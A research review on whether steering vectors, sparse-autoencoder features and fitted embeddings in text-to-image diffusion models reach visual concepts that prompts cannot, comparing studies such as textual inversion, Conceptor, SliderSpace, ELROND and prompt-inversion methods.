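In the tests on shapes, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model only the prompt that follows the caption template. When no training picture had a square in front, "a red triangle behind a green square" failed, but they didn't try "a green square covering a red triangle", a sentence that repeats "square" three times, or a string of unrelated words. The T5 encoder can encode all of these. The denoiser wasn't trained on most of the resulting encodings, but it wasn't trained on the steered encoding either, and the steered encoding works.

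Tests of large models also often use only one form of prompt. Cheng and colleagues used one template to ask text-to-image models for between 0 and 20 objects. The best model, a version of FLUX, was typically off by 3.5 objects. The models did worse at putting an object in a requested place, and the team found colour saturation uncontrollable. Another template might give different results.

A wider test would take little compute. By their theorem, if at least 1% of random paraphrases of a request work, trying 368 is enough to find one that does with 95% confidence. A search guided by the model's response could also find working prompts that are much rarer than 1 in 100.

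The way a request is embedded also affects what a model can produce. Sethi and colleagues trained models on the same pictures of circles, with radii from 5 to 20 pixels given as numbers, and then asked for sizes outside this range. The models drew the right size 51.5% of the time when a simple linear layer embedded the number, but only 7% and 10% of the time with two other standard embeddings. A failed request can therefore result from the embedding as well as from what the model has learned about circles.

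Language models show a similar gap between fitted vectors and the obvious wording. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) put 256 fitted vectors at the start of a model's input and found that they moved its predictions most of the way towards those of a better-trained model, mainly by making it check intermediate results. Written instructions to check intermediate results did not have this effect. But this comparison, too, covers only instructions that somebody thought of, so other text might still work.

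### Whether the fitted vector adds information

A more serious objection is that the vector may supply the front square itself instead of uncovering an ability that the model already had. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fit the vector to pictures of exactly what they want to see, whereas a prompt is not fitted to those pictures.

Fitted vectors can carry information about how something looks. The method in *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) uses three to five pictures of a new concept to learn a pseudo-word, which is a word vector that belongs to no real word. The image model stays frozen, yet the pseudo-word captures fine visual details and works in new prompts. If the pictures show an object that the model never saw in training, the vector must have supplied at least some of the object's appearance.

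*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) discusses the same problem for language models, where training can either elicit an ability or teach one. A model that has an ability but doesn't show it can score the same as a model that lacks it. Both can then improve with training, so we can't tell from better scores alone whether training elicited the ability or taught it. The paper proposes measuring how many bits of information about the task training has to store in the model.

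One reply is that the weights are frozen. A vector can't produce an image by itself, and the denoiser turns the same vector into a different picture for every seed. Theory and experiments also show limits to what fitted inputs can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can't memorise some datasets, whatever prompt vectors we fit. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict tosses of coins with random biases. Fitted vectors improved its predictions on new tasks, but could not make them optimal when the coin had one of only two possible biases.

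Yet frozen weights don't guarantee that the ability was already there, because a fitted input can sometimes get useful behaviour from an untrained network. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) made networks trained to classify photographs recognise handwritten digits by changing only their input. Networks with random weights did poorly at this, which suggested that the original training mattered. But in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) proved that some two-layer networks with random weights can also perform a new task with high accuracy. In their experiments, larger untrained networks could do so too if certain layers started with suitable values.

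The cases where steering fails are a better reply. Choosing between a red and a blue triangle takes one bit of information, but a vector of thousands of numbers couldn't make the choice reliably when no caption had mentioned the back colour. So a fitted vector can't supply everything in its target pictures, and its success depends on what the denoiser has learned to respond to. This makes it more plausible that the model had already learned to draw a front square, but doesn't prove it, since a vector might be able to supply one kind of information and not another.

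### Separating the picture's contribution from the model's

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, come closer to measuring what the target pictures contribute. They give a frozen diffusion model one picture of an unseen combination and try to generate others like it. Their method adds noise to the picture, follows the model's score to nearby images to which the model assigns especially high probability, and combines several of these images to guide generation. As a control, they guide generation with only the original picture and a fixed amount of random variation around it.

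The F1 score compares the generated pictures with other real pictures of the same combination, and is high only if the generated ones look real and cover the variety of the real ones. One dataset has handwritten digits in different colours on coloured backgrounds, with 40 of the 160 combinations missing from training. On this dataset the method scored 63.0% and the control scored zero, so the model must have contributed a good deal. But the control's pictures were full of speckled noise, which makes the control easy to beat.

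On CelebA faces, with 23 unseen combinations of attributes, the control scored higher than the method, 20.2% against 15.6%. The method's pictures were more often realistic examples of the combination, but they covered less of its variety. Training extra weights on the generated pictures raised the score to 24.7%, but the model was then no longer frozen. So for faces, it remains unclear how much came from the model and how much from the picture.

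### An experiment that would decide

Neither the study by Park and colleagues nor the one by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues shows a concept that the model clearly has and that no prompt can reach. Park and colleagues used no pictures of the target, so their edits can hardly have taught the model what a small blue circle looks like, but an unusual prompt worked just as well. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found a front square that the expected prompt does not produce, and nobody has found another prompt that does. However, they fitted their vector to pictures of that square, so the vector may have taught the model the concept.

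The evidence from Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also concerns points more than directions, because they fit a new vector for each target and apply it to the same starting prompt they fitted it for. To show that the model has a direction for squares in front, they would need to fit the vector on some combinations of colours and shapes and test it on others.

An experiment original to this report would address both weaknesses. Researchers would keep the model that has seen squares only at the back and train a second one on the same data with every square replaced by a star. They would then fit a vector for a front square in both models, using the same pictures and number of steps. The second model is a fairer control than a network with random weights, which may fail because it can't draw anything. Finally, they would search for a string of words that minimises the same loss on the same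 pictures, so that the search for a prompt uses as much information about the target as the search for a vector.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The vector works equally well in both models | The vector supplies the square |
| The vector works only in the model that has seen squares, and some string works there too | The model can draw a front square, and an unexpected prompt reaches it |
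| The vector works only in the model that has seen squares, and no string works | The model can draw a front square that no tested prompt reaches |

Part of the search could be exhaustive. Each caption is seven words long, and the captions use only eight different words, so there are 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, possible strings of that length, few enough to compute the loss for every one. Prompts with other words would still need a guided search, because the T5 encoder encodes those words too.

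## Directions found without any prompt for them

In the experiments on controlled data, researchers chose a target and then fitted a vector to it. Other methods first collect many vectors from a model and look for structure among them, and people then work out what each direction does. If some meaningful directions have no words to describe them, these methods have the best chance of finding them, because nobody has to name anything before the search.

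### Searching first and naming later

Principal component analysis, which Ohib and colleagues applied to prompt pairs, also works on unlabeled vectors. Each component must be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which causes trouble when concepts overlap. If older people in a set of pictures often wear glasses, the first component may mix age with glasses, and the second must be perpendicular to that mixture even if no concept lies in that direction. The method also can't return more directions than the vectors have dimensions.

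A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary. The features need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than an activation has numbers. A feature is active for a given activation when it is part of that sum.

### A dictionary for SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that makes a picture in one to four denoising steps. They chose four of the U-Net's blocks that take in the prompt, because removing these changed the pictures most. They ran 1.5 million captions through the model and recorded each block's update at every cell of a 16 × 16 grid. This gave 384 million vectors per block, from which they learned 5,120 features.

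The team turns a feature on by adding a multiple of its vector to the block's update, either everywhere or only in cells that a user has painted over. One feature gave tiger fur to a pirate's face and to a cat. The features also worked without further training in the original SDXL, which takes many more steps. One block appears to affect composition, another local detail, and a third colour, texture and style. The team found the fourth hard to characterise because changing its features had only subtle effects.

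They tested whether a feature stands for one thing by taking ten of the pictures that activated it strongly and measuring how similar CLIP's vectors for those pictures were. For the composition block, they compared the features with single neurons and with principal components:

| Pictures compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Activate the same sparse feature | 0.76 |
| Activate the same neuron | 0.65 |
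| Activate the same component, among the first 50 | 0.66 |
| Activate the same component, among all of them | 0.58 |
| Chosen at random | 0.57 |
| Made from the same prompt | 0.89 |

Most principal components therefore pick out pictures with little more in common than random ones, while the sparse features do much better.

In a second test, they generated two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig, and transferred the pig's most distinctive features into the bunny's generation. In eight of nine kinds of edit, sparse features brought the picture closer to the new prompt, for a given amount of change, than neurons or whole activations did. The exception was deleting an object, because the object sometimes moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Transferring whole activations also worked well, so the main advantage of the features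 is finer control.

All the activations came from prompted pictures, and the team found no unused features after training. Each feature is therefore active in pictures that some prompt produces, at least with some seeds. For the composition block, the team also generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to an automatic description of each feature. The feature was active in 60% of these pictures on average, compared with 6% for a random baseline. Steering can still do things that these prompts can't, such as strengthening a feature in only one corner of the picture.

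Being able to describe a feature doesn't guarantee a prompt for it. In the block that was hard to characterise, one feature is active on the lower right part of faces and another along the left edge of the main object. From these descriptions, a user can tell where each feature is active, but not what to ask for to get its effect.

### The diagonal that nobody noticed

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied a feature for which this didn't work well. The feature, number 9984, came from an existing sparse autoencoder for one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on stylised pictures. The pictures that most activated it had no object or texture in common.

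The researchers therefore constructed a picture to activate the feature as strongly as possible. Starting from a picture made by steering with the feature, they computed how each number in the compressed image affected the feature's activation, changed the numbers slightly to increase it, and repeated this 100 times. Penalties kept the picture from turning into meaningless fine-grained patterns. For feature 9984, the resulting pictures had coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, whichever seed or denoising step they used. The activation reached 10.6, compared with 3 to 4 in ordinary generation. Once the researchers knew to look for diagonals, they could see the same arrangement in the original examples.

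The feature was hard to notice, but "diagonal composition" is an ordinary phrase that anyone can put in a prompt. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared the constructed pictures with example images and with steering, but not with pictures from a prompt that asks for a diagonal composition.

Their steering results also make the feature a weak candidate for a direction that prompts can't reach. Adding its vector during generation gave grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal. The feature seems to detect diagonals, but there is no evidence that it produces them, which is the basic test for a concept direction. The study also covers only one layer of one model, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

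### Decomposing the variety within one prompt

Two methods look for directions in how pictures from one prompt, such as "a picture of a monster", vary with the seed. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, computes a CLIP vector for each, and finds the principal components of those vectors. For each component, it trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the image model, that moves the picture's CLIP vector in the component's direction when switched on. Because the adapter changes the model's weights, this isn't steering in the strict sense. A language model then names the adapters from pairs of pictures.

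In *ELROND*, Skierś and colleagues object that this organises the variety according to CLIP, which may divide it up differently from the image model. Their own method finds directions in the text encoding, using only the image model. They generate 10,000 pictures of a concept and repeatedly draw pairs, A and B. They add noise to A, let the denoiser guess the clean picture, and measure how far this guess is from B:

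L = ‖f(e, A) − B‖².

Here f is the guess and e is the text encoder's vector for the concept word. The gradient of L with respect to e is

g = 2Jᵀ(f(e, A) − B),

where the matrix J describes how the guess changes when e does. Moving e in the direction of −g shifts the guess towards B.

The matrix also filters out differences that the word can't affect. Suppose a picture had just two numbers, the length of a dog's fur and the dog's position. Suppose also that e had two coordinates, and that raising the first by one unit lengthened the fur by 3 units, raising the second by one unit lengthened it by 4, and neither moved the dog. If the dog in B has fur 1 unit longer than the dog in the guess and stands 5 units further right, then −g is 2 × (3, 4), or (6, 8). Moving e in this direction lengthens the fur, and the difference in position has no effect on −g.

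Skierś and colleagues collect 10,000 such gradients per concept and decompose them with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. They can then add the resulting directions to the word's vector when generating new pictures. Pictures from one prompt differ only because of their seeds, so the search depends on varying the seed. Which seeds are used matters little, however. When the team repeated the search with two separate sets of pictures, about 93% of the space found from one set was also in the space found from the other.

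For each of five everyday concepts in SDXL-DMD, a fast version of SDXL, the researchers kept 65 to 95 principal components. Moving along the directions they found changed pictures about three times as much as moving the same distance in random directions. These component counts are well below the roughly 1,950 dimensions at which the earlier counting argument would begin to rule out prompts for some directions. The comparison with 1,950 covers only one word's vector at a time, though, and the researchers discarded components with little variation.

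### A model in which the prompts are fully known

To check the method, Skierś and colleagues trained a small model on pictures of single shapes. Squares varied only in colour, which takes three numbers to describe. Triangles also varied in size, and circles varied in colour, size and position. The correct number of dimensions was therefore three for squares, four for triangles and six for circles.

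The method estimated three, four and eight directions. For squares and triangles, about 95% of the space it found matched the true one. For circles, it recovered 97% of the true space but added two extra directions. Shifts along the extra directions changed the picture six to nine times as much as random shifts of the same length, so they were not just noise in the estimate.

The extra directions matter here because this model's "prompts" are completely known. Each consists of nine numbers, which a linear layer turns into a vector of 64 numbers. Prompts can therefore change the vector in only nine independent directions, and training never constrains how the model responds to the other directions. Skierś and colleagues suggest that the model learned to respond to some of those as well. If so, they would affect the picture even though no prompt could produce them.

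But the team compared the extra directions only with the six attributes of a circle. The other three inputs select the shape, so the extra directions might partly turn a circle into a square, which a prompt can do. The team also measured only how much the pixels changed, so we don't know whether the change was recognizable. Both points would be easy to check by removing all nine prompt directions and looking at the pictures the remainder produces.

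### Beyond prompts, or beyond one prompt

In the large models, both methods make pictures more varied. Skierś and colleagues added three random directions at a time and generated 10,000 pictures per concept. These varied more than the fast model's ordinary pictures for every concept, and more than pictures from *SliderSpace*, on a measure of perceived difference. A vision-language model classified the main difference between pictures as one in the concept itself, rather than in background or style, in at least 96% of pairs. The advantage over *SliderSpace* depended partly on computing time. With equal computing time, *SliderSpace* produced more varied pictures of cars, and the two methods were nearly level for dogs.

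Much of this variety is not new to the SDXL family. Developers train fast models like SDXL-DMD to imitate a slower one, and the imitation tends to give similar pictures whatever the seed. Skierś and colleagues measured how closely each method's pictures matched 10,000 pictures from the slower SDXL, using FID, for which lower is better:

| Concept | Fast model alone | With *SliderSpace* | With *ELROND* |
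|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.6 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Cat | 38.8 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Dog | 50.3 | 38.3 | 25.1 |
| Monster | 104.0 | 136.9 | 99.6 |
| Person | 86.9 | 41.5 | 38.9 |

A method does well on this measure if it restores the variety the slower model produces without steering. A direction that led to something no prompt produces would, if anything, worsen the score.

Gandikota and colleagues tested whether their directions produced more diverse pictures than better prompts did. People who saw grids of pictures side by side chose *SliderSpace* as more diverse than the plain prompt 72% of the time, but only 63% of the time when a language model had expanded the prompt. In a separate test on artistic style, the team decomposed "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into 64 directions. People found the results more diverse than those of the generic prompt in 87% of comparisons, but more diverse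 than those of prompts with real artists' names in only 54%, which the team treats as a tie. The names came from a list of 4,388 artists SDXL can imitate, which enthusiasts compiled by hand.

So the directions mostly add variety beyond what a single prompt gives. They start from differences between pictures that the prompt already produces, and many have simple names. In FLUX.1-schnell, for instance, *ELROND* found directions for a dog lying down and a person seen from behind. Users can find such options without thinking of them first. Combining several directions might still produce images that no prompt does, but neither study searched for prompts that would reproduce the most unusual results.

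### Easier to edit than to word

The argument that some directions are hard to put into words relies more on the experience of people who use them. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), a post by Gytis Daujotas on the forum LessWrong, describes a sparse autoencoder for the vectors that CLIP computes from pictures. Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator, can turn such a vector back into a picture, so a user can alter the picture by changing a feature, without any prompt.

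In *Case Study*, Daujotas (2024) then trained a second autoencoder on five million pictures. About 60 features were active in a typical picture, and several often seemed to concern the same thing, so Daujotas grouped features that pointed in similar directions and changed each group as a unit. Many groups had an obvious visual meaning but were hard to label precisely. Changing the groups made it easy to adjust concepts that were difficult to specify in a prompt.

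Daujotas's report that sliders are convenient is credible, since a slider can make a small change that would take several attempts at rewording. But the evidence consists of demonstrations, and Daujotas didn't have people try to reach the same picture with both sliders and prompts. Something that is hard to label precisely may still have a rough description that works as a prompt.

In the first post, a human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen features had a clear effect on a standard picture, but rated only 63% of the automatic labels in a random sample as good or great. If the samples are representative, at least a quarter of the features had a clear effect but no good label. Some of these may be hard to put into words, but others were just labelled badly. For example, one reader easily described a feature labelled "Harmful stereotypes" as casual photographs of trans women in nice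 dresses.

### What has no name

In a 2026 essay for the magazine *Right Click Save*, the artist and legal scholar Primavera De Filippi makes the stronger claim that a prompt can reach only what people have already described in words, and that training on human preferences narrows the range further. To get past these limits, De Filippi explores image models with vectors and reference pictures. De Filippi says that most of the results are ugly or dull, but that a few are new and meaningful.

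Whether a model's "latent space", De Filippi's term, has regions that no prompt can reach depends on which space is meant. Schaerf points out that the term can refer to the starting noise, the text encoding, the layers of the denoiser or the compressed image. In the text encoding, there are so few prompts relative to the size of the space that almost every point is far from any of them. It is disputed whether some of those points give meaningful pictures that no prompt could give. De Filippi's essay supports this claim with an artist's judgement, without a search for prompts that might give the same pictures.

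Lacking a name is also not enough to put a thing out of reach of prompts. Ordinary words can describe a nameless thing, and a prompt doesn't even have to consist of real words. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested invented words built from suggestive sounds and found that they gave more coherent pictures than random nonsense did. Three of them, "snudgeoid", "crashax" and "broomix", each produced a new kind of visual entity that had no name before somebody typed the prompt. These examples don't show that every nameless thing has such a prompt.

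### The directions that researchers throw away

Published lists of directions don't reliably show how many lack names, because researchers tend to keep the ones they can describe. Sometimes their definitions require this. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, defines concepts through natural-language descriptions and an interpretable feature as one that tracks a single concept. Under these definitions, a feature that nobody can describe is not interpretable, even if it changes the picture consistently.

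The choice of tools adds to the bias. *SliderSpace* usually searches for variation in CLIP's vectors, and CLIP was trained with captions, so qualities that captions rarely mention may have little effect on those vectors. Gandikota and colleagues got similar diversity when they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a vision encoder, which suggests that the bias may not be large, though they still labelled the directions in words.

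Not every discarded direction is a concept that language misses. Skierś and colleagues show some that barely change the picture and others that fill it with chaotic textures. Many of the most active features in Daujotas's first study concerned image borders, compression artefacts and tiny differences in light. A direction may also have no name because it has no single effect. According to *RankT2I* (2026), the directions from an earlier method, NoiseCLR, are hard to interpret because their effects change with the strength of the edit and the denoising step.

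Researchers could separate meaningful directions from noise without asking anyone to name them. They could show people a few pairs of pictures, before and after a change along one direction, and ask them to pick out the same change in new pairs made from other seeds and prompts. If people could do this reliably, the direction would have a recognisable meaning even if none of them could say what it was. For directions that pass this test, researchers could then search widely for prompts that produce the same change.

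## Attempts to put a direction into words

Researchers could test whether prompts can reach a direction by starting with the vector and looking for wording that has the same effect. So far they have worked on parts of this task. For example, some have searched for prompts that reproduce a given picture, and others have compared vectors computed from text with vectors computed from images.

### Describing what a learned word shows

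The pseudo-words in *An Image is Worth One Word* are vectors that someone could try to describe. The method, textual inversion, relies on the text encoder's first step, which looks up a stored vector for each token. The team adds a placeholder, S*, to the vocabulary and puts it into neutral sentences such as "A photo of S*". They then fit its vector as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted their steering vectors, by minimising the frozen denoiser's error on the example pictures. The fitting starts from the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat" or "sculpture", and takes about two hours. A user can then ask for "an oil painting of S*".

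The team also tried replacing the pseudo-word with a description. They showed annotators four pictures of each object and asked them to describe it well enough for an artist to recreate it. Each object received five descriptions of at most 12 words and five of at most 30. Pictures generated from these descriptions looked less like the object than those generated from the pseudo-word, according to both CLIP similarity and a survey. The annotators mentioned the most prominent features but left out details such as the colour pattern of a teapot. Prompts with descriptions were also harder to vary, possibly because the description of the object affected the picture much more than the setting did.

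The annotators wrote for an artist and could not revise their wording after seeing what the model drew, so better descriptions might have worked.

Looking up the nearest real word doesn't help either, because pseudo-words are often far from every real word. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that a pseudo-word learned for a cat points away from "cat" and "kitten", and that pseudo-word vectors are much longer than real-word vectors. In *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025), a learned vector was more than 50 times as long as the average vector for an attribute word. The original textual inversion team found that vectors closer to real words combine better with the rest of a prompt but capture less detail.

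### A concept as a weighted sum of words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, make pseudo-words easier to read by building them from real words. Their method, Conceptor, represents a concept as

w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₅₀w₅₀,

where each w is the vector of a real token and no weight α is negative. A small network assigns a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Stable Diffusion's vocabulary. The team trains it so that the weighted sum helps the denoiser predict the noise in 100 pictures of the concept, and then keeps the 50 tokens with the largest weights.

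The team broke one picture of a snake down into the words "twisted" and "gecko". When they removed "Monet" from the sum for a picture of a painter at work, the painting disappeared, although the prompt had not mentioned Monet.

For 188 concepts, Chefer and colleagues compared the sums with an automatic caption and with text from PEZ, a 2023 method that searches for a string of tokens whose CLIP vector matches the vectors of the target pictures. A lower FID is better.

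| Source of the pictures | CLIP similarity to the target pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 50 tokens | 86.2 | 9.8 |
| String of tokens found by PEZ | 79.1 | 18.2 |
| Automatic caption | 78.7 | 23.7 |

For comparison, two sets of pictures made from the original prompts had an FID of 7.1. The sums came close to this value, unlike the texts.

Each of the 188 concepts has a prompt that works perfectly, because the team made the target pictures from prompts such as "a painter". PEZ didn't find equally good prompts, so its shortfall is a failure of the search and doesn't show that text can't reach these concepts. We should expect similar failures when nobody knows whether a working prompt exists.

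### Why the sum is not a prompt

A weighted sum of words gives the encoder a different input from a prompt containing the same words. Suppose "gecko" had the vector (1, 0) and "twisted" had (0, 1), and Conceptor gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The pseudo-word would be the single vector (0.8, 0.6), in a single position. The prompt "twisted gecko" instead puts (0, 1) in one position and (1, 0) in the next. Neither position contains the sum, and the prompt doesn't include the weights.

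A word can also have a different effect in the sum than it has alone. In the sum for "bridge", the token "link" adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture, but as a prompt by itself it produces Link, the video game character. So someone who reads the list of words can't reliably predict the picture, let alone write a sentence that produces it.

Keeping only the few most important words is not enough either. For a set of professions, reducing the sum from 50 tokens to 10 lowered the CLIP similarity from 87.0 to 82.9. A list can still describe a concept well without working as a prompt for it. When Chefer and colleagues asked people which text best captured a set of pictures, Conceptor's list received 70% of the 160 responses, the caption 27% and the output of PEZ 3%.

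### Searching for a prompt that reproduces a picture

Prompt inversion is the search for a prompt that makes a model reproduce a given picture. According to *PROVE* (2026), researchers judge a recovered prompt by CLIP similarity, by how closely its pictures match those from the original prompt, and by whether people can understand it.

*EDITOR* (2025) comes closest to translating a vector. It encodes an automatic caption of a picture, adjusts the encoding until the model reproduces the picture, and converts the result back into text. Since almost no encoding matches a prompt exactly, the conversion can only be approximate.

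*PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) searches through readable descriptions instead. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in text, first writes ten descriptions of the target, each about 50 words long. In each of five rounds, it combines pairs of good descriptions, using the target as a reference, and sometimes corrects the result. The image model, a small version of FLUX.2, generates three pictures from each new description, and the method keeps the ten descriptions whose pictures most resemble the target. The search produces 60 descriptions in all, so as a baseline the team had the same vision-language model write 60 descriptions at once and kept the best.

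The table shows the average similarity between target and result, measured by CLIP, BLIP and DreamSim, for 100 photographs of everyday scenes. In VGD, a language model writes a prompt with guidance from CLIP.

| Method | CLIP | BLIP | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| VGD | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Best of 60 plain descriptions | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Five rounds, guided by CLIP | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
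| Five rounds, guided by DreamSim | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Simply asking a good vision-language model for descriptions worked better than the older methods, perhaps partly because those methods were designed for other image models. The further rounds helped less. In comparisons, people preferred the final pictures 521 times and the pictures from the plain descriptions 435 times. Guiding the search with CLIP raised the CLIP score but slightly lowered the DreamSim score, so some of the gain may be specific to the measure that guides the search.

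Part of the gap between a similarity of 0.83 and a perfect 1 comes from the seed. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* recovered prompts for pictures that a model had generated from known prompts. The CLIP similarity was 0.807 with the recovered prompt alone and 0.928 with the recovered starting noise as well. This noise was computed from the target picture, so it may carry over more of the picture than an ordinary seed would. A fairer reference point would be the similarity between the target picture and one generated from the original prompt with a new seed. A recovered prompt can score higher than that on average only by describing details that the original prompt left to chance.

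Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023), in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, consider a user who likes something that one seed happened to produce, such as a particular style, but can't describe it. Their method adjusts the text encoding so that other seeds give a similar picture. This moves information from the seed into the encoding without anyone having to describe it in words.

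All these methods aim at one picture, so they test whether prompts can reach points, not directions.

### Letting captions describe a direction

Researchers can check which captions a direction separates instead of searching for a prompt. In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) recorded h-space activations for "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". They then ranked gender-neutral captions by whether each caption's activations were closer to those for the man or the woman. The caption closest to the man described a bald head with a well-groomed beard, and the one closest to the woman described shoulder-length hair with soft curls. From the ranking alone, ChatGPT concluded that one person tended to have shorter, neater hair and the other longer, more elaborate hair.

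The description is accurate but would make a poor prompt for the direction, because asking for short, neat hair could easily produce a woman with short hair. ChatGPT described the direction in terms of hair because the captions it saw described hair, and any automatic description is limited by the captions' vocabulary.

The team also looked for directions without choosing a contrast first. They collected activations for 24,700 captions of food pictures, grouped similar activations automatically, and had a language model name what the captions in each group shared. The groups included square dishes, pots of soup, takeaway boxes and purple vegetables. When they added the average of a group to the activation for "a photo of food", the picture changed to match that group. Adding the averages for both square dishes and pots of soup gave a square pot.

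Those pictures used a single seed, so they don't show how reliable the effect is. More importantly, every activation came from a caption, so the search starts from words, as paired prompts do. Captions seldom mention composition, so this method might well have missed the diagonal feature in Stable Diffusion.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, use a model's own language abilities to describe its visual vectors. They work with models that read pictures and answer questions about them. For a question such as which word best describes an object's colour, they approximate the path from visual vector to answer by a single matrix, which then assigns words to any visual vector. But the output is the best word in a fixed vocabulary, whether or not that word is adequate. And because these models don't generate pictures, the method can't check whether the word would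 produce what it describes.

### Strings that are not language

PEZ often returns fragments such as "moschbizitalk", which the encoder can process just as it does English. A direction could therefore be reachable by some string of tokens but not by any natural-language prompt.

For *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Andrew Fraser invented 200 words from sounds such as "cr-" in "crash" and "-oid" in "android", and generated 16 pictures from each with Stable Diffusion 1.5. He measured a word's coherence as the share of its pictures whose most similar picture, among all 5,664 in the study, came from the same word. Coherence averaged 0.37 for the words built from these sounds, 0.21 for random pronounceable words and 0.14 for strings of consonants.

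Seven of the invented words scored a perfect 1, but Fraser discarded four because they contained or suggested real words. "Skogum", for example, contains the Swedish word for forest, and the model generated images of forests. The other three consistently produced images of humanoid robots ("snudgeoid"), dune buggies ("crashax") and a character in the style of Franco-Belgian comics ("broomix"). Ordinary words describe these images quite well, so these cases don't show that invented words can produce images that English prompts can't.

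The consonant string "wtxmtb" also scored 1. Fraser regards this as an accident of how CLIP splits the string into tokens. Even so, the result shows that a string meaningless to human readers can reliably produce one kind of picture. A search restricted to English would exclude it. But Fraser chose the words first and then looked at the pictures, and finding a string for a target chosen in advance is much harder.

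Fraser's other experiment suggests that descriptions can be weak substitutes for names. The prompt described Marilyn Monroe without naming her, using phrases such as "platinum blonde", "beauty mark on cheek" and "1950s Hollywood glamour". Only 9 of 111 pictures came close to looking like her, although the model's training data included pictures of her. Fraser tested only one set of phrases in this round and judged the likeness by eye. Later rounds did much better, but they involved training extra weights. If a description works this poorly for a familiar face, we have less reason to rely in practice on the argument that we can always describe what has no name.

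### The same direction in text and in pictures

Some models generate both text and images with the same weights, so words and visual directions can be compared more directly. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies three of them, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. These models generate an image one token at a time, as they do text, rather than by diffusion. The researchers could therefore compute a vector from text and add it to the activations of image tokens, or the reverse.

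The researchers chose eight concepts and wrote 100 pairs of sentences for each, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". They also made 100 pairs of pictures per concept by having an image editor change the same scene in opposite ways. The text vector is the mean difference between the paired sentences' activations at the last word. The image vector is the mean difference between the paired pictures' activations, averaged over all image tokens. They scaled both vectors to length 1 and added them at early, middle or late layers.

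Each vector was tested by using it to steer the model on 20 neutral prompts at a range of strengths. An AI judge saw the steered and unsteered outputs in random order and was asked which showed more of the concept, such as happiness. The vector's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the strengths, with ties counted as wrong. For pictures, recovery is the text vector's score divided by the image vector's score, so a recovery of 1 means that a vector made from words works as well as one made from pictures.

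In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text. The next table gives the averages over all three models and all layers.

| Concept | Recovery of text vectors on pictures | Recovery of image vectors on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
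| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Far or near | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Values above 1 reflect weak image vectors and don't show that words capture visual concepts better than pictures do. Recovery is the text vectors' score divided by the image vectors' score, so it rises when image vectors score low. The values above 1 come from Emu3.5 and Liquid, where average recovery on pictures was 1.10 and 1.20. In the middle layers of these two models, image vectors scored only 0.44 and 0.43 on pictures, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Multiplying the averages gives text vectors a score of roughly 0.5 in Emu3.5 and Liquid and 0.7 in UniAR, so text vectors work best in UniAR, where their recovery is lowest.

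The vector for left and right failed almost completely. Even without transfer, it had a moderate effect only on UniAR's pictures. As in the work of Ohib and colleagues, averaging over the whole picture probably discarded most information about position. This may be another case where users can at least state in a prompt what a single vector can't represent.

The text and image vectors also point in related directions. In UniAR's middle layers, their cosine was between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of the eight concepts, while random directions stay within about 0.03 of zero. Text and pictures occupy separate regions of the model's space, and the average happy picture is more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. The step from sad to happy is still similar in both regions.

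For size and distance, the two vectors were almost at right angles in those layers. But for every concept except left and right, the text vector recovered more than 80% of the effect on pictures in some range of layers in each model. Two vectors can therefore point in different directions and still have similar effects, so a large angle between a direction and every known prompt difference would not prove that prompts can't produce that direction's effect.

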